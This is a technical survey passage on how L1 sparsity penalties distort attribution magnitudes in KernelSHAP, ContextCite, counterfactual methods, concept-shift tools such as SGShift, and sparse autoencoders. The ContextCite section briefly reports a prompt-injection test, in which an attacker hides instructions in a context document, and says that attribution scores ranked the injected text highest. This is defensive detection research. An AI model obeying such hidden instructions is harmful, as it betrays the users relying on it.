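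When effects are additive, KernelSHAP divides the total effect of the dropped features equally among the kept ones, regardless of their size, so small entries change most in relative terms. Whether the kept values rise or fall depends on the signs of the dropped effects. If the two dropped effects had been −0.8 and −0.3, the kept values would be 4.45 and 1.45. This reduction looks like L1 shrinkage but is not caused by λ.

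The error can be large when many features each matter a little. Suppose a model has 30 features with an effect of 1 each. A list of ten would show an arbitrary ten of them at 3 each. The sum would still match the prediction exactly, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error. Adding an entry for "all other features" would preserve the total and keep the listed magnitudes correct.

This has mattered more since version 0.47.0 of the library, which made selecting ten features the default. Under the old default, KernelSHAP used AIC to select features only if it had evaluated less than 20% of the possible subsets. With 13 features there are 8,192 subsets, and the default number of samples, 2 × 13 + 2,048 = 2,074, covers about a quarter of them. The old default therefore estimated all 13 values, while the new one keeps ten features and distributes the attribution of the other three among them.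 So different versions can give different magnitudes for the same feature and prediction. Requesting all of the model's features avoids the redistribution, and one can still shorten the list for display.

### ContextCite

Language models often answer from documents in their prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies which parts of those documents caused a particular statement. These parts may not support the statement, because the model may have misread them.

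The method divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and deletes a random subset, with every subset equally likely. It then computes the probability p that the model would still generate the original statement, and repeats this for 32 to 256 random deletions. The surrogate is a Lasso that predicts the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than p, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Its yes-or-no inputs record whether each source was present, and its coefficients are used as the attribution scores without a second fit.

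The Lasso shortens the list of sources and also reduces the number of deletions needed. Each deletion requires one run of the language model, and contexts are long. The articles in one test set, TyDi QA, average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. In one example, the method used 32 deletions for a context of 98 sentences. With fewer deletions than sentences, ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The L1 penalty makes the problem solvable on the assumption that few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found evidence for this assumption by deleting each source separately. Often only a few sources changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, even in long contexts. The Lasso also needed far fewer model runs than least squares to predict the logits accurately on deletions not used for fitting.

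How much shrinkage the scores contain depends on the penalty strength, which the method always sets to 0.01, and on the scaling. In scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*, a page of the manual for the software library that ContextCite uses, the Lasso objective is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\alpha\|w\|_1$$

How much a penalty of α = 0.01 affects the accuracy of the scores depends heavily on how the inputs and outputs are scaled. Each source is present in half of the samples, so its variance is 0.25. If the sources are uncorrelated and nothing is rescaled, each score loses α/0.25 = 0.04. A source that halves a small probability has an effect of about 0.69 on the logit scale, so its score would lose about 6%. Standardising the inputs first would reduce the loss to 0.02. If an implementation also divided the logit by the number of tokens in the statement and multiplied the scores back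 afterwards, the loss would rise to 0.4 for a 20-token statement, more than half of the 0.69 effect.

The formula for uncorrelated sources is also only approximate at these sample sizes, because sources that the method deletes independently still correlate by chance. The typical correlation between two such sources is about 0.18 across 32 deletions and 0.06 across 256. With few deletions, the scores are therefore noisier as well as smaller.

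The main tests compared ContextCite with attention weights, gradients, text similarity and the effect of deleting each source individually. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or outperformed all the other methods, and more deletions improved it further. The tests measured how far the statement's log-probability fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. Neither measure would change if every score were half its proper size.

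The applications rely on rankings too. Language models judged the correctness of their own answers better when they saw only the top-ranked sources instead of the whole context. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document, the injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time. Some of these attack sets were small, with 20 handcrafted cases and 22 optimised ones for Phi-3-mini. The injection was more likely to rank second or third when it changed the answer only slightly. A ranking is enough to find a suspicious sentence, but an alarm with a fixed score threshold would need accurate magnitudes, which these results don't establish.

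Deleting a single source and rerunning the model directly checks one score, but it measures something slightly different from the linear surrogate. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the statement's logit is 4 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either one alone leaves the logit at 4, so this check gives both a score of zero. The surrogate averages over contexts in which the other sentence is missing half the time, so it gives each a score of 2 before any shrinkage. Neither number is wrong, but a reader can't tell from either one that the sentences can replace each other.

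### Interactions

A surrogate can represent this substitution if it has a term for the pair as well as one for each sentence. The difficulty is the number of possible terms. A context with 1,000 sources has almost 500,000 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. *ProxySPEX* and its predecessor SPEX look for the few groups that matter. *SPEX* (2025) adapts a sparse Fourier transform, an algorithm that recovers a function from few measurements if most of its Fourier coefficients are zero or negligible. Here each coefficient belongs to a set of features. If xᵢ is −1 when source i is present and +1 when it is absent, the logit in the two-sentence example is

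$$3-x_1-x_2-x_1x_2$$

The last term is the interaction. A linear surrogate omits it and predicts 1, 3 and 5 for zero, one and two sentences, but the true values are 0, 4 and 4.

These terms are uncorrelated when all deletions are equally likely, so, unlike in KernelSHAP, leaving out a small one does not, on average, change the best values of the others. *SPEX* also notes that small noise in the model's outputs stays small in the coefficients. Shapley values and several other attribution scores have simple formulas in terms of these coefficients, so one sparse set of terms is enough to compute them all. But each score then omits the contribution of every interaction the algorithm missed.

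According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier package for interaction scores becomes impractical beyond about 20 features, while SPEX handles around 1,000. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX because it first trains gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, to imitate the language model's outputs on masked inputs, and then extracts the interactions from the trees. It reproduces the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single number. Correct coefficient sizes improve this faithfulness score, but the score only measures the prediction as a whole, so a set of terms can predict well even if some of its coefficients are inaccurate.

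### Penalties on masks

Image explanations often use a mask, which assigns each region a value between 0 and 1 for how much of it to delete or blur. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) searches for a small deletion that sharply lowers the model's score, with an L1 penalty on the amount deleted. A mask value is the amount of a region deleted, not the size of that region's effect on the score. Suppose the score is linear and completely deleting each of four regions would lower it by 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3. With a penalty of 0.5 per region deleted, the best mask is 1, 1, 1 and 0, because only the first three deletions lower the score by more than 0.5. The first and third regions get the same value, although the first has more than six times the effect.

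Real networks are not linear, so mask values can also fall between 0 and 1. An intermediate value marks the point beyond which further deletion would change the output too little to justify the added penalty, which is different from the size of the effect. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) later replaced the penalty with a fixed area and searched for the mask of that size with the greatest effect on the output, which removes the need to choose λ. With an area of two features, the mask in the example is 1, 1, 0 and 0, which identifies the selected features but not the sizes of their effects.

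### Training the model for sparse attributions

The methods above shorten the description of a model without changing the model. One can also train a model so that its predictions depend on fewer features. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani and colleagues (2020) found that training against small worst-case changes to the input gives sparser attributions. In a linear model, this happens because an adversary who can move every input by up to ε can lower the score for the correct class by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, so the training discourages large weights much as an L1 penalty does. Erion and colleagues (2021) add a term to the training objective that directly rewards attributions concentrated on few features.

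Either kind of training can shrink attributions without making the explanation inaccurate. If it lowers a model's weight on a feature from 5 to 4.5, the new model's output changes by 4.5 per unit of that feature, so an attribution of 4.5 is correct. It would be wrong only as an estimate of the relationship in the training data. A Lasso surrogate fitted to this model with λ = 0.5 would give an attribution of 4, and the further reduction of 0.5 is an error in the explanation.

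Sparse training can still indirectly make short explanations more accurate. If a model's predictions depend on only eight features, a ten-feature KernelSHAP explanation can include all of them, so no omitted feature's effect inflates the attributions of the others.

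## Sparse explanations of a change

The attributions in the previous section divide a prediction among features. An explanation can instead describe a change, such as how far an applicant's income would have to rise to flip a loan decision, or how one dataset differs from another. An L1 penalty can make the magnitudes in these explanations too large as well as too small. It concentrates the change on a few features, which then have to move further, but it can also stop the search before the change is large enough to flip the decision.

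### Counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues look for an input x′ that lies close to the original x and gets a target score y′ from the model f. They solve

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

where d is their scaled L1 distance. In practice they minimise over x′ with λ fixed, raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough to the target. The search can end in a local minimum, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

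Suppose a model's score is linear, with weights of 2 and 1 on two features, and the score has to rise by 4. Any changes δ₁ and δ₂ with 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 4 achieve this. The smallest in the L2 norm is (1.6, 0.8). The smallest in the L1 norm is (2, 0), because the first feature raises the score twice as much per unit. The L1 solution changes only the first feature, so it has to change it by more. Both explanations are correct, but changing the first feature by 1.6 is enough only if the second also changes by 0.8.

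The law-school data show a mild version of this. For the student whose scaled L2 counterfactual appeared earlier (an exam score of 33.1 instead of 48 and an average of 3.5 instead of 3.7), the L1 distance gives an exam score of 32.4 and leaves the average unchanged. For each of the five students Wachter and colleagues list, the L1 distance changes the exam score by at least as much as the L2 distance does, and by at most 0.8 points more. These results come from a search that restricted race, the third input, to its two valid values. When the search could also assign fractional or negative values to race, the two distances gave very different answers. One student's exam score rose by 17.5 points under L1 and 9.8 under L2, while another's rose by 6.4 points under L1 and 11.8 under L2.

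The penalty can also make the change too small. Suppose the method changes only the first feature and minimises (4 − 2δ)² + λ|δ|. The minimum is where 4 − 2δ = λ/4, so λ = 2 gives δ = 1.75 instead of 2, and the score rises by 3.5 instead of 4. For a feature with weight w, the change is too small by λ/(2w²), so the shortfall is larger for weaker features. With the same 12.5% shortfall, the recommended income for the applicant who needs another £15,000 would be £43,125 instead of £45,000.

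One solution is a hard constraint, which limits the search to inputs that reach the target. In the example, this gives exactly (2, 0). Hard constraints suit linear models, for which solvers can handle them exactly. For neural networks, Wachter and colleagues approximate this constraint by searching over λ. Because their λ multiplies the misfit, the remaining gap in the example is 1/(4λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 0.01 at λ = 25. The gap never reaches zero, so the final error depends on when the search stops. In a test on diabetes data, they asked what would give a patient a risk score of 0.5, and the three answers they print all have a score of 0.51.

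### Penalties with a margin

A different measure of misfit can close the gap completely. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, introduced the contrastive explanation method, which looks for two things. A pertinent positive is a small part of the input that is enough to produce the same classification by itself. A pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the classification. For an image of a handwritten 3, for example, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. For an input x₀, the method finds the pertinent negative δ by minimising

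$$c\cdot\max\{m(\delta),-\kappa\}+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Here m(δ) is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, to penalise changes that make the input unrealistic.

The two middle terms are an elastic-net penalty on the change. In the two-feature example, if the change must reach the target exactly, the solution is (1.6 + 0.1β, 0.8 − 0.2β). Strengthening the L1 penalty moves it steadily from the L2 solution to (2, 0) at β = 4. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) applies the same penalty to tabular data, where an addition means moving a feature further from a base value.

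The first term, a hinge loss, falls at a constant rate until the new class leads by κ. Unlike a squared misfit, it does not flatten out near the target, so a weak penalty cannot stop the search early. For one feature with weight 2, a gap of 4, β = 1, κ = 0 and no autoencoder term, the change is 1.5 at c = 2 and exactly 2 at any c of 2.5 or more. A positive κ makes the change larger than necessary. With κ = 1 and a large enough c, the change is 2.5, a quarter more than the decision requires.

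The table shows what these choices do in the two-feature example.

| Procedure | Change | Rise in score (needed: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change | (1.6, 0.8) | 4 |
| Smallest elastic-net change, β = 1 | (1.7, 0.6) | 4 |
| Smallest L1 change | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Squared misfit plus L1 penalty, λ = 2 | (1.75, 0) | 3.5 |
| Smallest L1 change with a margin of 1 | (2.5, 0) | 5 |
| Smallest L2 change, second feature then reset | (1.6, 0) | 3.2 |

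### Shortening a finished counterfactual

The last row of the table shows the risk of removing features afterwards. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) nevertheless do this with DiCE, a method that returns several counterfactuals at once, in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They want each counterfactual to change few features, but the number of changed features is not convex, so they leave it out of the objective and modify the counterfactuals after the search.

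The objective that Mothilal and colleagues use in DiCE combines a hinge loss, a distance and a reward for diverse counterfactuals. The distance is the scaled L1 distance of Wachter and colleagues for continuous features, and counts each change as 1 for categorical features. The hinge loss reaches zero when the log-odds of the desired decision reach 1, a probability of about 0.73, although 0.5 is normally enough for that decision. Mothilal and colleagues chose a hinge because a loss that pulled the probability all the way to 1 would encourage large changes. The diversity reward can also enlarge the changes, since it grows as the counterfactuals move apart. The magnitudes from DiCE are therefore large enough to produce the desired decision, but often larger than necessary.

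The margin makes it easier to remove changes from the counterfactual later. If the search returns (2, 1), the score rises by 5, and resetting the second feature still leaves the required increase of 4. If it returns (2.4, 0.2), the score also rises by 5, and the reset leaves an increase of 4.8. The decision still flips, but the remaining change of 2.4 in the first feature is 20% larger than necessary unless a further search reduces it.

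The number of changed features and the size of the changes are separate properties. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), which builds on DiCE, calls them sparsity and proximity. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) measured both for DiCE on logistic regression models. Across six datasets, DiCE changed between 2.2 and 6.5 features on average. The largest change to a numerical feature averaged 6.08 on a dataset where DiCE changed an average of 2.8 features, and 1.34 on the one where it changed 6.5.

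Averages like these can also favour methods that often fail. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that difficult cases may need larger changes, which raise a method's average only if it solves those cases. Suppose ten applicants need a change of 1 and ten need a change of 3. A method that succeeds for only the first ten has an average change of 1, while one that succeeds for all twenty has an average of 2 and looks worse.

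### Differences between groups

Some explanations describe a change for a whole group. The simplest is a translation, which adds the same amounts to the features of every member. If three applicants need increases of 1, 2 and 5, a translation of 5 works for all of them but is far more than the first two need, and a translation of 2 fails for the third. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) keeps one direction for the group but finds the shortest step that flips the decision for each member. Lengthening the step until the decision flips also corrects any shortfall that a penalty left in the direction vector. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) also lets the step vary, and it divides the inputs into groups with separate directions. A penalty limits the number of groups, which also keeps the explanation short because there are fewer directions to read.

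Analysts often compress a dataset into a few dimensions, notice clusters and want to know how they differ. Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, explain the difference between each pair of clusters with a sparse translation. They find the translations using compressed sensing, a family of techniques for recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. They also require the translations to be consistent, so that going from A to B and then to C gives the same total as going directly from A to C.

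Estimating each pair separately with an L1 penalty would break this rule. Suppose groups A, B and C have averages of 0, 1 and 2 on one feature. With soft thresholding at 0.5, the translations are 0.5 from A to B, 0.5 from B to C and 1.5 from A to C, although the two steps add up to only 1. One way to make them consistent is to penalise only the positions of B and C relative to A, and to calculate the translation from B to C as the difference between those positions. That translation is then 1, which is correct because both positions shrank by the same amount, but the translations from A are still too small. The choice of reference group thus determines which differences are underestimated.

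### Moving a fixed number of features

Kulinski and Inouye avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of features that change. Their explanation is a transport map, a rule that moves each point of the source dataset so that the result resembles the target dataset. The k-sparse version picks the k features whose averages differ most between the datasets. In its simplest form, it then shifts each of these features by the full difference in averages and leaves the others unchanged.

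If the four-effect example describes differences in averages, setting k = 2 gives 5 and 2, while an L1 penalty strong enough to leave two features gives at most 4.2 and 1.2. Unlike in KernelSHAP, dropping features does not inflate the values of those that remain, because each difference in averages is calculated separately. The choice of features still depends on units, and Kulinski and Inouye warn that explanations can mislead if the scales do not match what the user expects.

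To help users choose k, they propose a score called PercentExplained:

$$1-\frac{W_2^2(\text{moved source},\text{target})}{W_2^2(\text{source},\text{target})}$$

W₂² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other. If the two datasets differ only in their averages, W₂² is the sum of the squared differences between those averages. In the four-effect example, moving two features by 5 and 2 explains 97.5% of the shift, and moving them by 4.2 and 1.2 still explains 93.2%. The score falls by only 4.3 percentage points, although the second magnitude is 40% too low.

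A map can also get the averages right and explain very little of the shift. Kulinski and Inouye compared online comments about women with comments about men, using roughly 30,000 words as features. Moving every comment by the same amount along ten words explained 2.8% of the shift, while letting each comment move by its own amount explained 16.8%. A constant translation adds the same small amount of the word "man" to every comment, but a real comment either contains the word or doesn't.

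An average can also hide differences between groups of people. In US census data from 1994, the chance of earning more than $50,000 was 20 percentage points lower for women than for men. Kulinski and Inouye then split the people into four clusters and computed a separate translation for each. In a cluster of middle-aged people with bachelor's degrees, the chance was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women. The overall 20-point figure is accurate but greatly understates the gap in this group.

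### SGShift

A model can also fail on new data because the relationship between its features and the outcome has changed, which is known as concept shift. For example, a symptom may predict hospitalisation less strongly after a new virus variant appears. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, developed SGShift to find the features responsible. It keeps the model trained on the source data fixed and learns a correction δ from labelled target data:

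$$g(\mathbb{E}_T[Y\mid X])=h_S(X)+\phi(X)^\top\delta$$

The function g sets the scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome, and h_S is the source model's prediction on that scale. By default, φ(X) consists of the standardised features, though it can include interactions. SGShift chooses δ by minimising the average prediction loss on the target data plus λ‖δ‖₁.

One could instead train a second model on the target data and look for a sparse pattern in the difference between the two models. But Lyu and colleagues argue that this difference would include both models' errors, so it might not be sparse even if the real change is. SGShift also has less to estimate from a small target dataset, because it keeps the source model fixed and learns only the correction.

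Here the penalty shrinks the estimates towards "no change" instead of "no effect". If a feature's true coefficient fell from 5 to 3, the correction should be −2. If the penalty shrinks it by 0.5, the estimate is −1.5, and the corrected model uses 3.5 instead of 3. The estimated change is too small, so the new model stays too close to the old one. The same bias affects penalised comparisons of two language models, which a later section covers.

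Lyu and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation on the target data when they want to improve predictions. To find the shifted features, they either rank features over a range of λ or use a rule based on the expected number of false selections. The rule takes the smallest λ at which the estimated share of false features is low enough. For their COVID-19 data, with 30 features, five of them selected and a permitted false share of 5%, it gives a λ of about 0.02. Only 16% of the target patients were hospitalised, so the data contain relatively little information about each coefficient. If the features are uncorrelated, this λ shrinks every correction by at least about 0.15 in log-odds, which is small next to a correction of 2 but half of a correction of 0.3.

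Lyu and colleagues found that performance was stable when they varied λ from a tenth to ten times its selected value, but the magnitudes would be less stable. In the four-effect example, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 leaves the first three features in the same order but reduces the third from 0.75 to 0.3. The corrections therefore need refitting before anyone interprets their magnitudes.

### Absorption and knockoffs

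The source model may have been wrong about a feature before anything changed. Basic SGShift would then report this old error as a shift. The absorption variant, SGShift-A, adds a correction ω shared by both datasets, so that δ contains only what is specific to the target. The penalty on ω is weaker than the penalty on δ, so the method uses the shared correction first.

The extra term, ω, can also absorb part of a real shift. Suppose the source model is correct, the true shift on one uncorrelated feature is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. With λ = 0.1, basic SGShift gives 1.9. SGShift-A with the same penalty on δ, half that penalty on ω and equal weights for the two datasets gives ω = 0.1 and δ = 1.7. The reported shift is now too small by 0.3 instead of 0.1. This is partly because each dataset's misfit gets a weight of only one half, which makes the penalty relatively stronger,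 and partly because ω is penalized less than δ and absorbs some of the change.

SGShift-K uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations but no additional information about the outcome. It fits a correction using the features and their copies together, and counts a feature as shifted only if its coefficient is clearly larger than that of its copy. The same penalty applies to both, so shrinkage harms this comparison less than it harms the coefficients themselves. Under certain assumptions, knockoffs can control the expected share of false features among those selected. Basic SGShift has a Lasso-type error bound on the corrections, but Lyu and colleagues do not claim that it recovers the exact support. SGShift-K selects features but does not produce a corrected model.

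### What the SGShift experiments measure

Lyu and colleagues tested the three versions on data about diabetes readmissions, COVID-19 hospitalisations and hospital costs. They used one model to generate artificial outcomes from real patient records, and changed its response to randomly chosen features in the target data. They then trained a second model on the source data and tried to identify those features. They used four model types in each role, which gave 16 combinations per dataset and 48 settings in total.

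The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5. Each range covers the three datasets, and settings where the two models had the same type are averaged separately from those where they had different types. In the dense shifts, more than 60% of the features changed.

| Method | Few features changed | Most features changed |
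|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression on the difference between two models | 0.64–0.83 | 0.54–0.79 |
| WhyShift (decision tree on that difference) | 0.67–0.76 | 0.52–0.74 |
| Difference in SHAP values | 0.76–0.82 | 0.60–0.86 |
| SGShift | 0.79–0.92 | 0.71–0.89 |
| SGShift-A | 0.80–0.94 | 0.71–0.89 |
| SGShift-K | 0.86–0.99 | 0.82–0.95 |

SGShift-K had the highest AUC throughout. The basic version usually beat the baselines, but comparing SHAP values worked slightly better on the COVID-19 data with dense shifts (0.86 against 0.80 with matching model types). When Lyu and colleagues also controlled the false discovery rate, SGShift-K found 21% to 92% of the changed features in the sparse settings, with at most 5% false selections on average. On the diabetes data, it missed at least half of the changed features.

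An AUC, like the main measures for ContextCite, does not depend on the size of the estimates. The experimenters set the size of each artificial change and could have compared it with the estimated correction, but they scored only detection in their benchmarks. In their case studies, they also interpreted only the names of features and the signs of their corrections. After the Omicron variant appeared, the top feature was respiratory failure, with a negative correction. This sign agrees with medical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease, but the agreement does not test how much weaker the association became.

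Performance recovery depends more on magnitudes. On data without artificial changes, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance with fewer than a third of the features, and sometimes with only one. For one model of hospital costs, six of the 64 features were enough to recover all of the lost performance. Reweighting the source data, which corrects only for changes in the features, recovered at most 15%. Lyu and colleagues also examined 87 cases in which an income model trained on one US state did worse in another, and SGShift corrected all of them with fewer than half of the features.

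These results support the claim that a short correction can repair much of the damage, but they do not show that each coefficient is accurate. With squared error, if every correction is too small by the same fraction s, the model still recovers 1 − s² of the possible improvement. For example, it recovers about 90% when every correction is 32% too small.

### Shifts without target labels

Outcomes for new data are often not yet available, so a model's performance on those data has to be estimated. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) assume that the joint distribution of the outcome and a few features changes, while the distribution of the other features given the outcome and those few features stays the same. Their framework, SEES, learns a weight for each source example to make the source data resemble the target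 data, then uses the weights to estimate the model's performance on the target data.

The two versions of SEES handle sparsity differently. SEES-c, for continuous features, penalises the sum of the features' total contributions to the weights, much like an L1 penalty on groups of coefficients. The weights must average 1, so the penalty cannot shrink all the contributions at once, but it can distort their relative sizes. SEES-d, for discrete features, fixes the number of shifted features and fits the weights without a penalty.

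Chen and colleagues did check magnitudes in one case. They took COVID-19 test data in which 40% of both younger and older people tested positive, and created target data in which 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. A positive older person should therefore get a weight of 2 and a negative one a weight of 1/3. SEES-d correctly identified age as the shifted feature, and its weights had a mean squared error of 0.002 and a correlation of 0.996 with the true weights. It estimated a 16.7% gap in accuracy, close to the true 15.5%, while two methods that assume simpler kinds of shift estimated 26.3% and 1.58%. The test covers one artificial shift that fits the method's assumptions, but it allows the estimated quantities to be checked as well as the support.

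*Entropic Projection Alignment* (EPA; Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) also reweights the source data, but without an L1 penalty. For a candidate set of features, EPA divides each feature into ten bins and finds the weights closest to uniform that make the share of examples in each bin match the target. It tries different sets, estimates how far each reweighted dataset still is from the target, and selects the smallest set whose distance is within 5% of the best. Whenever matching weights exist, the selected features' bin shares match the target exactly, so there is no systematic shortfall. The 5% tolerance affects only which features are selected.

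Amoukou and colleagues tested the explanations mainly on shifts they created by splitting datasets on one feature at a time. In one group of tests where outcomes also changed, EPA found the responsible feature in 86% of cases, SEES-c in 83% and SEES-d in 23%. The features SEES-c selected correlated more strongly with the true one than EPA's did (0.82 against 0.73). EPA took 4.6 seconds on average, and SEES-c took 448. Since only one feature defined each split, these tests cannot show whether a method gets the relative sizes of several changes right. EPA gives a set of features without a coefficient for each, so a user who wants to know how much a feature changed has to compare its distribution in the two datasets.

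The choice between EPA and SGShift depends first on whether target labels are available. Chen and colleagues point out that if the features have the same distribution in both datasets, a method that uses only the features will find no change in performance, however much the outcomes have changed. If respiratory failure were as common as before but led to fewer hospitalisations, EPA could not detect the change without the new outcomes. SGShift could estimate it from labelled patients, but its penalty would make the estimate too small.

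## Sparse autoencoders and the attributions built on them

An L1 penalty biases an SAE's encoder toward activations that are too low, and this bias carries over into explanations that use those activations. Many explanations of a model's output multiply each latent's activation by its downstream effect. If the activation is too low, so is the attribution, and the missing part is counted in the SAE's error term.

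### Shrinkage in a single latent

Suppose an SAE has one latent, whose direction has length one, and the concept it represents is either absent or present with strength 1. Let a be the latent's activation when the concept is present, and c the penalty strength. The loss on those inputs is

$$(a-1)^2+c|a|$$

The loss has slope 2(a − 1) + c, where a is the latent's activation and c is the penalty strength, so it is lowest at a = 1 − c/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a penalty strength of 1, which makes the activation 1/2, even though an activation of 1 would let the SAE reconstruct the input perfectly.

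For a concept of strength g, the same calculation gives g − c/2, which is soft thresholding again. Some implementations average the squared error over the d entries of the activation vector. The misfit is then (a − g)²/d, so the penalty carries more weight and the learned activation becomes

$$a=g-\frac{cd}{2}$$

A concept weaker than cd/2 never activates the latent. With c = 0.002 and d = 512, the shift cd/2 is 0.512, so a concept of strength 5 loses about 10%, one of strength 1 loses about half, and one of strength 0.4 doesn't activate the latent. In a model with 4,096 entries per vector, the same c would give a shift of about 4.1.

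In this example, the solution does not depend on how often the concept occurs. If the concept is present on a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies both the misfit and the penalty, so it cancels.

The result does depend on the length of the latent's direction. If the direction has length r, the latent contributes ra to the reconstruction, and the loss is (ra − 1)² + ca. The best contribution is

$$ra = 1-\frac{c}{2r}$$

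With c = 1 and r = 10, the contribution is 0.95 and the penalty only 0.095. A longer direction reduces the shrinkage further, but it also removes the reason to keep the list short, because any number of latents can then be active with almost no penalty. Fixing the direction's length at one, as described earlier, prevents this and makes each activation equal to the length of the latent's contribution.

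In a real SAE, several latents are active at once and their directions overlap. The formula for correlated features then applies with the cosines between directions in place of the correlations, but only approximately, because the encoder computes all activations in one step instead of solving for the best values on each input.

### Measurements on Pythia-70m

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. Each SAE had 2,048 latents, and an average token activated between 13 and 81 of them, depending on the layer. The penalty strength was 0.002, as in the calculation above.

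If the activations are too low, the reconstructed vectors should be too short. Wright and Sharkey therefore divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original vector. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

Individual latents can have much larger errors than a ratio of 0.89 suggests. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions and true activations of 5 and 1. If both lose 0.5, the length of their combined vector falls from 5.10 to 4.53, a ratio of 0.89, but the stronger latent has lost 10% of its activation and the weaker one 50%.

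The ratio can also be low without any shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an unbiased SAE still produces reconstructions shorter than the originals if it misses part of the input. For example, one that fails to reconstruct 20% of the squared length has a ratio of about 0.89. Wright and Sharkey's ratios alone are therefore not enough to determine how much of the shortfall the penalty caused. Retraining without the penalty gives better evidence of its effect.

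### Retraining without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey added a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder. They then trained parts of the SAE further on reconstruction error alone, with the rest frozen. Retraining any part of the encoder, even just its offsets, made far more latents active because there was no longer a sparsity penalty. They therefore focused on versions with a frozen encoder, which keep the same latents active on the same tokens.

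They measured the reconstruction error. They also replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the language model's perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so a smaller rise means a better reconstruction. The table gives averages over the six layers.

| Parts retrained | Reduction in squared error | Share of the perplexity rise removed |
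|---|---|---|
| All parts, with the penalty still in place | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and the decoder's constant | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors and the whole decoder | 8.76% | 24.11% |

The first row shows that the original SAEs had finished training, so the gains in the other rows do not come from extra training alone. Scaling factors, which change only the magnitudes, account for about two thirds of the best result. Most retrained versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, whereas the original training took six passes over 100 million.

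Retraining the whole decoder raised the length ratio in the first five layers to between 0.92 and 0.98, so at least this part of the shortfall was avoidable without making more latents active. Wright and Sharkey suggest that the remaining gap may come from concepts for which the SAE has no latent. In the last layer, where the ratio was already 0.995, retraining still lowered the squared error by 12%. It must have corrected something other than the overall length there, such as the latents' relative sizes or their directions.

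A scaling factor cannot fully reverse the shrinkage, because the penalty subtracts from activations rather than multiplying them. Suppose a latent's true activation is 2 on one input and 6 on another, and the encoder outputs 1.5 and 5.5. The factor that minimises the squared error is about 1.11, which gives 1.66 and 6.09. The weak activation is still 17% too low, and the strong one is now slightly too high.

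The penalty may also have caused the SAE to learn worse directions, which changing the magnitudes cannot fix. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that correcting the magnitudes of an ordinary SAE closed only a small part of the performance gap between it and the encoder they propose.

### Activation strength, frequency and regression dilution

If the one-latent formula held exactly, retraining would raise every latent's activation by the same amount. Weak latents would therefore need larger scaling factors than strong ones, and how often a latent is active would not matter. Wright and Sharkey tested this on layer 5, leaving out latents that were almost never active. Using the version with the whole decoder retrained, they correlated the change in each latent with the logarithms of its average strength and frequency.

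| Change and variable | Predicted correlation | Observed | With the other variable held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor and strength | Negative | −0.71 | −0.50 |
| Scaling factor and frequency | Zero | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Absolute increase and strength | Zero | −0.08 | 0.38 |
| Absolute increase and frequency | Zero | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The prediction about strength mostly held. Weak latents needed larger scaling factors, and strength had almost no correlation with the absolute increase, although the correlation was moderate when frequency was held constant. The prediction about frequency failed, because latents that were active more often needed more correction. Wright and Sharkey conclude that shrinkage mainly affects latents with frequent but weak activations.

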